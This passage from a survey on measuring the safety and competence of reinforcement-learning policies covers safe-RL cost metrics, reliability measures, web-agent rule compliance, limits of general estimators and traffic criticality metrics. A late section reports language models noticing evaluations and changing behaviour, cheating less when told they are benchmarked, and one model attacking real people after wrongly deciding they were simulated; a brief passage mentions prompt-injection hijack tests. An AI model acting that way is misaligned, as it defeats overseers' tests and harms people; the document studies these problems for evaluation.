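| WCSAC | 0.18 | 64% | 93 | 140 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 48% | 120 | 138 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 21% | 182 | 202 |

SAC-Lagrangian was the best of the five on the longest unsafe run and the worst on every other metric. It broke the rules most often, but in shorter stretches. Part of its lead on the longest unsafe run arises because Eckel and colleagues recorded only the worst episode in each batch. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task. The other three, including SAC-Lagrangian, collected one episode at a time, so their figures were far less likely to be high.

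TRPO-Lagrangian had a much lower mean cost than SAC-LB, but their worst-half averages were nearly equal. Each algorithm had three training runs, and each finished policy ran for only ten episodes, so small differences in the table mean little. WCSAC's result shows that penalizing tail risk in training does not guarantee a low tail cost in the finished policy.

Safety during training can also differ from safety afterwards. On the goal-reaching task, CPO had a fifth of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost per training step, but its finished policies had a mean cost of 43, compared with 27 for TRPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's average cost over the worst half of its test episodes was exactly twice its mean, so the other half had no cost.

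### Episodes that end early

A policy can lower its cumulative cost by ending the episode early. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and the episode stops if it falls. Suppose each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. A robot that speeds on 20% of its steps and falls after 100 steps has a cost of 20, while one that speeds on 3% of its steps and keeps going for 1,000 has a cost of 30. With a cost limit of 25, only the robot that fell passes.

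Eckel and colleagues saw this in the first third of training, when TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost per episode than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes. Its longest unsafe runs took up 85% of episode length, compared with 76% for SAC-LB, though TRPO-Lagrangian's larger batches again make this comparison unfair.

Dividing cost by episode length corrects for the shorter episodes of robots that fall early. But a robot that falls immediately may break no rules, so the evaluator also has to count the fall as a failure.

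Some training methods stop an episode once its cost passes the limit. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software library for safe reinforcement learning, explains that this is why some of these methods have a reported cost of exactly 25.00. A policy that reaches the limit in 50 steps gets the same score as one that reaches it in 900, so a fair test has to let episodes continue past the limit.

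### Variability across episodes and training runs

A policy with a good average return may still be unpredictable. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes metrics for two aspects of this. Dispersion is how widely results vary, measured by the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Risk is the average of the worst results. The paper applies both to returns, so a bad result means poor performance, which may or may not involve harm.

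| What varies | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Performance over time in one training run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations | Average of the worst drops, and of the worst falls below an earlier peak |
| Performance across training runs | Interquartile range across runs | Average of the worst runs |
| Performance of a finished policy across episodes | Interquartile range across episodes | Average of the worst episodes |

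Using changes between evaluations prevents steady improvement from counting as instability. The two measures of risk over time detect different problems. If a policy scores 100, 300, 250, 200 and 280 at successive evaluations, its largest drop between consecutive evaluations is 50, but its largest fall from a peak is 100.

A measure of dispersion can't replace a measure of risk. The policy that had a cost of 200 in five episodes out of 100 has an interquartile range of zero, the same as the policy that had a cost of 10 every time. The interquartile range excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results, where rare failures are.

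Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated movement tasks. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on dispersion and risk. During training, SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every metric. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies these metrics to agents that defend computer networks.

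Variability across training runs matters to someone who plans to retrain the policy or compare algorithms, but not to the buyer of a single trained policy, as discussed in the section on testing. In *CRAX*, which presents a newer safety benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they used ten. But they still call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, which does not measure the tail of the cost distribution.

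An agent can also be consistent while always failing. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, and agents that succeed 10% and 90% of the time both score 0.64.

### Repulsion from obstacles

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, propose scoring the shape of the paths that a policy produces. They borrow the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the study of fluid flows, where it measures how fast neighbouring particles drift apart. For a policy, it compares two almost identical starting states after T steps:

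exponent = (1/T) × ln(final separation / initial separation),

taken in the direction in which the separation grows most. If two trucks start 1 metre apart and are 8 metres apart after 20 steps, the exponent is ln(8)/20, or 0.10. It is zero if the distance stays the same and negative if the paths converge.

Mean boundary repulsion is the average exponent over all safe positions right next to an obstacle. A policy that has learned to avoid an obstacle should send nearby paths away from it in different directions, so a high value should indicate a wide margin of safety.

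Nasir and Zenati tested this on an agent that learned to cross three small grid worlds:

| Grid world | Before training | After 1,200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0.004 | 0.099 |
| U-shaped trap | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Scattered blocks | 0.085 | 0.081 |

In the first two worlds, repulsion rose sharply with training. Among the scattered blocks, the untrained agent scored slightly higher than the trained one, so repulsion did not show which agent had learned to avoid the blocks. Nasir and Zenati report no collision rates that would show whether higher repulsion goes with fewer collisions.

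The reasoning is also flawed, because paths separate both when they avoid an obstacle on different sides and when one gets past it and the other gets stuck against it. Elsewhere in the same work, a low exponent is desirable because it guarantees that a small disturbance stays small. For a policy that balances a pendulum, this guarantee is very weak, because the initial difference must be below 0.00000003 to keep the final difference below 0.05.

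A second set of metrics in the proposal is meant to detect traps by comparing the number of simulated paths that end in clusters away from the goal with the number that end at it. These metrics did separate the trained agent from the untrained one among the scattered blocks, with the ratio falling from 516 to 0.8. Nasir and Zenati also applied them to three tasks with continuous movement, but did not report mean boundary repulsion for those tasks. The evidence for repulsion as a safety metric is therefore mixed and comes only from small grids.

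### Success and safety in the same episode

Evaluators often report a success rate next to a safety rate, but these don't show how often the policy succeeds safely. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and obeys every rule on 60%. It could be completing anywhere from 20% to 60% of its tasks safely, depending on how much the two sets overlap. At 20%, it breaks a rule in two-thirds of the tasks it completes.

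For agents that operate websites, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, introduced a measure called completion under policy. "Policy" here means a written rule, such as asking the user before deleting a record. The measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rule:

completion under policy = (1/N) × Σᵢ Cᵢ × Pᵢ,

where N is the number of tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i, and Pᵢ is 1 if it obeys every rule on that task. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) reports this alongside the averages of Cᵢ and Pᵢ, so readers can see the overlap. The unified reliability metric from the section on testing applies the same idea to robots.

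Levy and colleagues tested three agents on 375 tasks. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. The share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% with one rule in force to 7.1% with five or more.

The gap between an agent's completion rate and its rate of completion under policy can be small because the agent fails before the rules apply. The agent WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without a violation. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply. Requiring success on every repeated attempt lowered scores further. The agent with the highest completion under policy scored 20% when one success in three attempts was enough, but 5% when all three had to succeed and comply.

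Newer agents do better. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a library of learned skills, each with conditions for its safe use. On tasks from the same benchmark, completion rose from 17.5% to 38.9%, and completion under policy rose from 14.2% to 31.3%. Completion under policy therefore more than doubled, but comparing it with plain completion shows that the share of successes that broke a rule stayed at about one in five.

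### The policy that never moves

A truck that stays in the depot never speeds or meets the gang, so its violation rate, cumulative cost, tail risk and longest unsafe run are all zero. It also behaves the same way every day, but it delivers no doughnuts. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software assistants, which are safe but useless if they never act.

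Ranking trained policies by cost alone can put the least useful ones first. In Eckel and colleagues' results for the goal-reaching task, the three algorithms with the lowest average costs (27 to 43) all had negative returns, so they achieved almost nothing. The two that reached their goals, with returns of about 26, had the highest costs (57 and 65).

Weak agents can also look safe because they can't do much damage. Chen and colleagues tested several language models on tasks in which hidden instructions try to hijack the agent. One small model completed 21% of its tasks, and 1% of the attacks on it succeeded. They describe this as failing safely, but the model may have been unable to carry out what the attackers wanted. The evidence of safety is stronger for a larger model that completed 88% of its tasks with no successful attacks.

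A policy that gives up the task isn't always safe. When Tetteh and Fleming strengthened the penalties for unsafe behaviour on the goal-reaching task, returns fell towards zero but the worst-10% average stayed above about 130. On two tasks where robots had to run without speeding, several methods brought this average within the budget while returns stayed high. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare tail risk only between policies with similar returns, and *Safe-Support Q-Learning* does the same with its two metrics.

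A safety metric covers only the harms its designer listed. For example, a test that counts only speeding and theft would not record a violation if a truck stopped in the middle of a motorway.

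## Whether one general method can exist

Every method so far fails in some cases. Novelty detectors stop robots that would have succeeded, criticality is zero for a truck that drives at random, and cost counts miss any harm their designer left out. Whether a general method can exist depends on what "general" means, because people use the word for three different claims.

A universal estimator would be one fixed program that takes any policy, task, context and available evidence, and returns an accurate probability of success. A general framework is a fixed list of questions that the evaluator answers anew for each system, like the five factors proposed by Israelsen and colleagues. A general recipe is a fixed procedure that gives a trustworthy answer once the evaluator supplies data from the place where the policy will work. Testing is the clearest example of a recipe. The Clopper–Pearson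 bound works for any policy if the evaluator runs enough independent episodes in the right conditions and can tell a pass from a fail.

General frameworks and recipes exist. A universal estimator can't, unless it makes assumptions that stop it from being universal.

### Two road networks with the same test record

Two road networks could differ only in one bridge, which is sound in one network and collapses under the doughnut truck in the other. No test run crosses the bridge, but every delivery to a new customer does. The truck's probability of reaching that customer is 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't.

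The argument against a universal estimator assumes that the estimator can use only the evidence collected so far, that this evidence is identical in both networks, and that the output must be a single probability, q. The estimator therefore gives the same q in both networks. Its error is 1 − q if the bridge is sound and q if the bridge collapses. These errors add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. An answer of 50% keeps the error down to one half but gives the dispatcher no information about whether the bridge is sound. Choosing q at random does no better on average.

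Looking inside the policy doesn't help, because the same truck runs the same software in both networks. More tests help only if the truck crosses the bridge in some of them. An engineer could inspect the bridge, but that would be new evidence about this particular network, and someone would have to know to collect it.

The easiest premise to give up is that the estimator must return a single probability. If it can return a range, then the range from 0 to 1 is never wrong for the bridge. But an estimator that returns this range too often is useless, so it has to detect when its evidence doesn't apply.

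Tests usually have some chance of running into a danger. Suppose one test episode in 1,000 uses a road with a trap on it. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss the trap is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Missing it hardly matters if real deliveries use the same mix of roads as the tests, since the trap then spoils only one delivery in 1,000, but it matters a great deal if the new customer lives on that road.

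In that case, the best estimate after a clean record is 73%. If there is no trap, this estimate is always 27 percentage points too low. If there is one, the estimate is 73 points too high, but only in the 37% of test series that miss the trap, so the average error is also 27 points. Any other estimate has a larger average error in one of the two cases. With 3,000 tests, the unavoidable average error falls to about 5 points.

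### Logs from other policies

A company with a large fleet has far more logged driving than test runs, so it might hope to evaluate a new policy from the logs. The section on forecasting showed that reweighting logged episodes fails when episodes are long. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved that this problem affects every possible method.

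Their assumptions sound generous to the evaluator. There are d known features of each state and action, and the expected return of any policy, from any point, is a weighted sum of these features. The logs cover all the features as evenly as possible. Even so, if an episode has H steps, there are tasks for which any method needs on the order of

(d/2)ᴴ

logged samples to estimate a policy's return to within a fixed margin with 90% probability.

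The proof constructs a task in which each step has d/2 ordinary states that appear in the logs and one special state that never does. The policy under evaluation starts in the special state and moves to the next special state at every step, whatever action it takes. Because returns are weighted sums of features, the return from a special state is √(d/2) times the return from an ordinary state at the same step. An ordinary state can have the same return as the special state one step later, so this factor multiplies over the episode. The only informative rewards in the logs come at the last step, where a coin toss sets the reward to +1 or −1. The policy's true return is 0 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is very slightly biased.

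With 20 features and 10 steps, this task has only 110 states and two actions. The coin gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.5 in one version and 0.500005 in the other, and telling the two versions apart takes on the order of 10 billion tosses. This is like the bridge example, except that the evidence differs very slightly between the versions rather than being identical.

The problem comes from the length of the episode, since the number of samples needed for a single-step episode grows only moderately with the number of features. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites later proofs that extend the bound to discounted returns and show that learning from a fixed dataset can be exponentially harder than learning by interaction.

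These are worst-case results, and Wang and colleagues also identify two conditions that avoid them. The first is that the logs resemble what the new policy will encounter. For a standard estimation method, they prove a bound on the squared error that multiplies together a mismatch factor for each step. Ten factors of 1.1 make the bound 2.6 times larger, while ten factors of 2 make it 1,024 times larger. The second condition is that the features are rich enough that, if a weighted sum of them describes the returns at one step, another weighted sum describes what those returns imply for the step before.

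The main theorem also allows logs that no single policy could have produced. Logs from one fixed policy always suffice to evaluate that policy. To prove a similar bound for evaluating a different policy from such logs, Wang and colleagues had to weaken their assumption about the features. Running the new policy avoids the problem, because the number of test episodes needed to certify a failure rate doesn't depend on their length.

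### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

An estimator that declines to answer in unfamiliar conditions has to recognize them after seeing only familiar ones. Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible in a 2022 conference paper, and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Their detector must sort familiar inputs into the right classes and flag all others as novel. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best detector of its kind as the number of familiar examples grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

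If every combination is allowed, the problem is not learnable, because familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose the truck has trained with loads of up to 200 kg, and a new customer sends an unfamiliar type of cargo that weighs 150–250 kg. A detector that sees only the weight can't tell whether a 180 kg load is the old type or the new one. The best response depends on how common the new cargo is, which can't be learned from the training data.

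Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images, but that number is so large that meeting the condition gives little reassurance in practice.

They also prove that detection is learnable for some narrower problems, such as images where the novel ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

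Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They let the amount of data needed vary from case to case instead of requiring one rate that holds in every case. Several of the negative results then become positive, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This is an improvement, but an evaluator who doesn't know which case applies may not know when there is enough data.

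Even a perfect novelty detector would not estimate competence, because policies can succeed in novel conditions and fail in familiar ones, as the section on uncertainty and novelty showed.

### The standard comes from the evaluator

Even with unlimited data, an estimator can't judge competence from the policy and its behaviour alone, because competence also depends on the user's standard. Two dispatchers with the same truck, roads and records may set different standards, so the truck can be competent for one and incompetent for the other. The records don't show which standard applies, so the estimator would give both dispatchers the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

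This is easy to fix if the evaluator can supply a written standard as an input. But the evaluator may leave something out of that standard without noticing. "Reach the end of the level" would have this problem as a standard for the CoinRun agent in the first section.

### What assumptions can buy

The most natural objection to these arguments is that they depend on contrived worst cases, and a worst case can indeed be unlikely, since most bridges hold. An evaluator who thinks there is a 5% chance that the trap exists before any tests should lower this to 1.9% after 1,000 clean ones, which puts the new customer's chance of a delivery at about 98%. The earlier answer of 73% comes from the same calculation with a starting estimate of 50%. The tests can't provide this starting estimate. It has to come from knowledge of roads and gangs, and it would be different for a surgical robot.

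Assuming smoothness can also help. Suppose the truck succeeds on 99% of runs with a 200 kg load, and an engineer knows that each extra 10 kg lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point. The engineer can then conclude, without testing at 230 kg, that the truck succeeds on at least 96% of runs with that load. Known dynamics can also support conclusions about untested conditions, because the physics of braking applies even on roads where nobody has tested the truck.

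Perhaps the most useful assumption limits how much conditions change. If no condition is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests, then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in tests.

A thousand test runs without a failure put the failure rate in testing below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If k = 5, the failure rate in use is below 5 × 0.3% = 1.5%, which meets the dispatcher's limit of 2%. For the customer on the road with the trap, k is 1,000, so the bound is 300% and tells us nothing. For the bridge, no finite k exists, so the test runs give no bound at all.

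Each of these assumptions is reasonable for some tasks and false for others, and someone who knows the task has to decide which apply. An estimator that relies on one of them can be accurate wherever that assumption holds, but it is then a method for one class of tasks, not a general method.

A framework avoids the problem because it makes no numerical claim until somebody fills it in. Its questions, such as how good the model is or whether the rewards match what the user wants, make sense for a truck, a drone or a language model. Israelsen and colleagues say their framework will not be an "out of the box" solution to every assessment problem. They hope it will help designers think through which assumptions an agent can check and which standards to use. The arguments above don't rule out this modest kind of generality.

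### One judge for every robot

Recipes are harder to assess by argument because their value depends on how much local data they need. Testing needs a lot, but a recipe that trains a detector once and reuses it elsewhere with little or no adjustment might need less. Results from the SAFE monitor are somewhat encouraging, since its scores still separated failures from successes on tasks missing from its training data, though less well than on familiar ones.

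The broadest evidence on such transfer comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark published in September. It tests whether a model can tell if a robot succeeded, given the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt. This should be easier than forecasting, since the outcome has already happened. Most of the methods in earlier sections also depend on this kind of judgment, because they need someone or something to label each episode as a success or a failure.

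The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, and 1,176 of them failed. Twelve sources recorded real robots and two used simulations. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or constructed afterwards. The outcome labels came from the original sources. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

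They tested thirteen vision-language models: six general-purpose ones, two trained for robot work in general, and five built specifically to detect robot failures. Each ran with its recommended prompt and settings where these were available, and without local adjustment. The table gives balanced accuracy for the thirteen sources that contain both successes and failures, where guessing would score 50%:

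| Source of the attempts | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of 13 | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks on a real arm, staged failures | 60 | 90% | 95% | 72% |
| Moving items between bins | 80 | 89% | 89% | 61% |
| Clips from many robots, graded for quality | 100 | 86% | 86% | 66% |
| Tabletop picking, placing and pushing | 139 | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| Five robot rigs at three universities | 120 | 83% | 83% | 63% |
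| Simulated arms, two task collections | 300 | 82% | 83% | 63% |
| Household scenes, failures edited from successes | 100 | 79% | 85% | 61% |
| Simulated Google robot | 300 | 72% | 79% | 63% |
| Policies tested at several laboratories | 100 | 72% | 73% | 62% |
| Low-cost arms stacking, inserting and folding | 300 | 71% | 78% | 60% |
| Kitchen-style tasks, staged mistakes | 144 | 67% | 75% | 61% |
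| Remote-controlled arms, 15 kinds of skill | 300 | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| Assembly on a task board | 124 | 60% | 60% | 52% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average over these sources, 77%, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it with 75%. Google has since released newer models. The best detector varied by source. On the fourteenth source, which contains 30 staged failures and no successes, Gemini caught 40% of the failures and Gemma 73%. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialized detectors, caught all 30, but only because it labels nearly everything a failure.

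Accuracy seemed to depend less on the robot than on what the judge had to see. The models did well when they could judge success from an object's final position, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. Navasardyan and colleagues base this on an informal reading of errors, mostly from Gemma, and did not classify every attempt. The assembly results support it, since no model scored above 60% on those tasks in the main comparison. In a repeat run with settings chosen to reduce randomness, Gemma reached 61%, and blacking out irrelevant parts of the picture raised this to 65%. With 124 attempts, differences of this size could be chance.

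When the evidence was ambiguous, Gemma, the model whose reasoning they read, tended to assume success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was still empty at the end, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Longer reasoning did not help, since Gemma's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

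The results for the five specialized detectors are the most relevant to transfer. The best of them, Guardian, averaged 63%. All five scored below the general models they were trained from, two by less than half a percentage point and three by 4 to 9 points. Training on local data raised Guardian's scores above its parent model's on the two sources that its own developers had collected, and on one of these it scored higher than any other detector. But the training lowered the average on the other eleven sources from the parent's 64% to 60%.

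A method can also fail on local data. On a balanced sample from its own developers' data, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. Its published accuracy of 81% hides this problem because about 80% of the attempts in the original test were failures.

Navasardyan and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the results without training. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. In the other approach, a model used four frames to pick the region that would settle the outcome, and the detector then judged a recording cropped to that region. Cropping raised Gemini's average from 77.3% to 79.7%. Accuracy rose by 11 points on the simulated Google robot but fell by 4 or 5 points on two other sources, so an evaluator can't assume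 that cropping will help on a new robot.

A judge this inaccurate is a poor substitute for counting failures by hand. Suppose it correctly labels 77% of failures and 77% of successes. If a policy fails on 2% of runs, the judge would label 24% of runs as failures. The evaluator can correct for this only by knowing the judge's error rates on this robot. If the correction assumes that the judge labels 77% of successes correctly but the true figure is 75%, the corrected failure rate comes out at 5.6%. Measuring the judge's accuracy on successes to within two points takes about 1,700 successful runs with known outcomes, while about 190 hand-labelled runs would measure the policy's failure rate just as precisely.

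FailBench covers only robot arms with simple grippers working on tabletops. The models saw only pictures, although four of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might reveal whether contact took place. The benchmark tests judgement after the fact and doesn't cover monitors that use a policy's internal signals. But it is good evidence that a detector's score on its developers' own data is a poor predictor of how it will do on someone else's robot.

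### When the policy can tell a test from real use

Recipes that rely on local data also assume that the policy behaves in use as it did in the tests. A policy acts on its observations, so its behaviour will follow the same pattern in both settings if the observations are the same, but any observable difference between the tests and real use can change what it does.

Frontier language models can detect much subtler differences than a truck can, and they often explicitly consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines such models before release. In one test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

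The figure is for one model in one test, and the model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true or acting differently. The test results are as informative as ever if awareness doesn't affect behaviour, but much less informative if it might. With the same share of aware episodes, 1,000 tests without a failure would include only 40 in which the model never raised the question. Those 40 alone would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 7%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000.

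cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws the same distinction between noticing a test and behaving differently because of it. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge that reviewed readouts of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

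The direction seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and the added line was an unusually obvious hint. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheats.

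At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially when the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially when it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, which suggests that they were trying to pass a different test.

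An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as doubling the failure rate seen in tests. It also isn't safe to dismiss a failure because the model thought the situation was unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model, during a test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

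Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use. This is another case of local calibration, and it needs records from real use, which don't exist before a model's first release.

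## Screening candidate metrics down to a usable subset

No metric works for every policy, so an evaluator has to choose among dozens of candidates for each policy. Computing all of them would help little, because they often disagree. Traffic engineers have had this problem the longest. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces metrics for safe driving back to 1967 and reports that the field still has no accepted metric, or set of metrics, for judging a vehicle.

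### What makes a metric usable

Six properties matter most: validity, reliability, available inputs, computing time, output scale and a defensible threshold.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) defines a metric's validity as how closely it represents the actual probability and severity of accidents. Checking validity requires data on accidents, which are rare. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, notes that a local road can take years to produce enough crashes for a reliable evaluation. Robots in a laboratory fail more often, so an evaluator can record a metric on failed and successful runs and check whether it distinguishes them.

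A metric is reliable if a small change in the situation produces only a small change in its value. Time to brake, which is the time left until braking can no longer prevent a collision, can fail this test. It is finite only when the calculation predicts a collision, so if the other car turns slightly, the value may jump to infinity even though the danger has hardly changed. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

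The inputs a metric can use and the time it can take to compute depend on when the evaluator needs the answer. A runtime monitor has only the data from the sensors and the policy, and its alarm must come before a crash to be useful. It cannot use true criticality, because measuring that requires a simulator. After a test has finished, a metric can take an hour to compute.

A metric's output scale limits how the evaluator can use it. A yes or no is enough for an alarm, but ranking situations by danger requires ordered values. The rule for when to let a policy act requires a probability, which most metrics don't provide.

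Thresholds are often the weakest part of a metric. For time to brake, Westhofen and colleagues found three different thresholds in the literature. One study treated braking as a viable way to avoid a collision only if at least 0.4 seconds remained, people in another judged 0.6 seconds to be critical, and others used 1 second, roughly a human reaction time. A limit of 0.4 seconds might suit an emergency system but miss too many cases in a search for dangerous moments in recorded traffic. For time to collision, *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports no consensus on which values signal danger unless they are very low, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It describes such metrics as reliable for ranking severity but not for measuring absolute risk. A threshold is easier to defend if it is based on the consequences of failures and false alarms, or on recorded runs of the policy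 being evaluated.

### From 43 traffic metrics to 14

Westhofen and colleagues turn these properties into a procedure for choosing metrics. They use "criticality" for the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues, not for the loss from random actions. Their suitability analysis has five steps:

1. List the properties that matter for the application and write a requirement for each.
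2. Rank the requirements by importance.
3. Assess every candidate metric, together with any model of motion it relies on.
4. Take the most important remaining requirement and discard every metric that fails it.
5. Repeat step 4 until no requirements remain. If the metrics run out first, relax a requirement, add candidates or conclude that no suitable metric exists.

The example is an unprotected left turn, in which a self-driving car turns across the path of an oncoming car. The aim is to find the most dangerous versions for later tests. Engineers would simulate many versions, calculate a metric for each, fit a statistical model to the results and search that model for the most dangerous versions. The metric therefore has to rank situations correctly, but it doesn't have to be fast to calculate.

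| Requirement, in the order applied | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Measures danger between road vehicles | 3 | 40 |
| Works for left turns at urban intersections | 16 | 24 |
| Gives values that have an order | 2 | 22 |
| Has high validity | 7 | 15 |
| Has medium to high reliability | 0 | 15 |
| Needs only inputs that the simulator provides | 0 | 15 |
| Suits automated vehicles, not only human drivers | 1 | 14 |

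(The 16 include conflict severity, which the paper's text appears to list by mistake as time to accident.)

Time to collision was among the 16. It works well when one car follows another, because both stay in the same lane and a faster follower will hit the car ahead if neither changes speed. At an intersection, the usual calculation often predicts no collision. Before a car starts to turn, the calculation assumes it will continue straight at the same speed and pass the oncoming car in the next lane.

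Time to collision can be infinite even when two vehicles' paths cross and they would collide. Suppose a truck is 30 metres from the crossing point and a car is 32 metres from it, both moving at 10 metres per second. If the calculation treats them as points, they arrive 0.2 seconds apart and never meet, so the time to collision is infinite. But a truck 8 metres long would still be blocking the way when the car arrived.

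Seven other metrics, including time to brake, failed for the same reason. Westhofen and colleagues note that using the vehicles' real outlines, or considering several possible paths, would reduce the problem, but their example assumed limited resources and therefore preferred simple physics. Time to collision failed with that model of motion, but might have passed with a richer one.

The validity requirement ruled out metrics that omit something important. The distance of closest encounter, for example, takes too little account of the turning car's speed. The researchers also removed two metrics because they were not sure enough that these were valid.

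The 14 remaining metrics include three versions of the acceleration needed to avoid a crash, three estimates of collision probability, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving the crossing and the other arriving. Combining the metrics is left to the user.

### How far to trust the result

The procedure is less objective than the exact count suggests. For many metrics, Westhofen and colleagues found no published evidence about validity, sensitivity or specificity, so they relied on their own judgement. They describe these assessments as hypotheses and call for quantitative studies with real and simulated data. They also assumed exact inputs, but real sensors make errors. On their companion website, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, they write that anyone who applies a metric must first analyse the specific application in detail.

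The ranking of requirements matters only when no metric meets all of them and the evaluator has to decide which one to relax. Otherwise, the same metrics survive whatever the order. The result depends far more on how each requirement is defined and who judges whether a metric meets it.

Later work has only partly filled the gap in evidence. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field again in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* and concluded that there is not yet a general, objective criticality metric for all scenarios. They still list how to validate and combine metrics among the open problems.

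One of the few quantitative tests used a car with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, simulated 5,050 highway trips of 400 metres, 50 of which ended in a crash. For each crash, they used the recorded movements of the other cars to find the moment after which no braking or steering could have prevented it. A good metric should raise an alarm by then. They compared three metrics that rest on different assumptions about what happens next:

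| Metric | The car itself | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Keeps its speed and direction | Keep their speed and direction |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric | Takes evasive action | Keep their speed and direction |
| MPrISM | Takes the best evasive action | One does the worst it can |

MPrISM detected the largest share of dangerous moments but raised more false alarms. In one trip, it raised an alarm while the car was safely overtaking, because its calculation assumed the other car would swerve into the overtaking car's lane. Time to collision missed a crash in which a car cut in, because that car was still in the next lane when the crash became unavoidable. All three metrics missed a crash in which two cars moved into the same lane. MPrISM missed it because it represents each car as a single circle.

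Yan and colleagues suggest MPrISM for a safety guard, where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and the PEGASUS metric for judging a vehicle in road tests. Their ground truth is unusually objective, but 1% of the trips ended in a crash, a far higher rate than on real roads, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in real driving.

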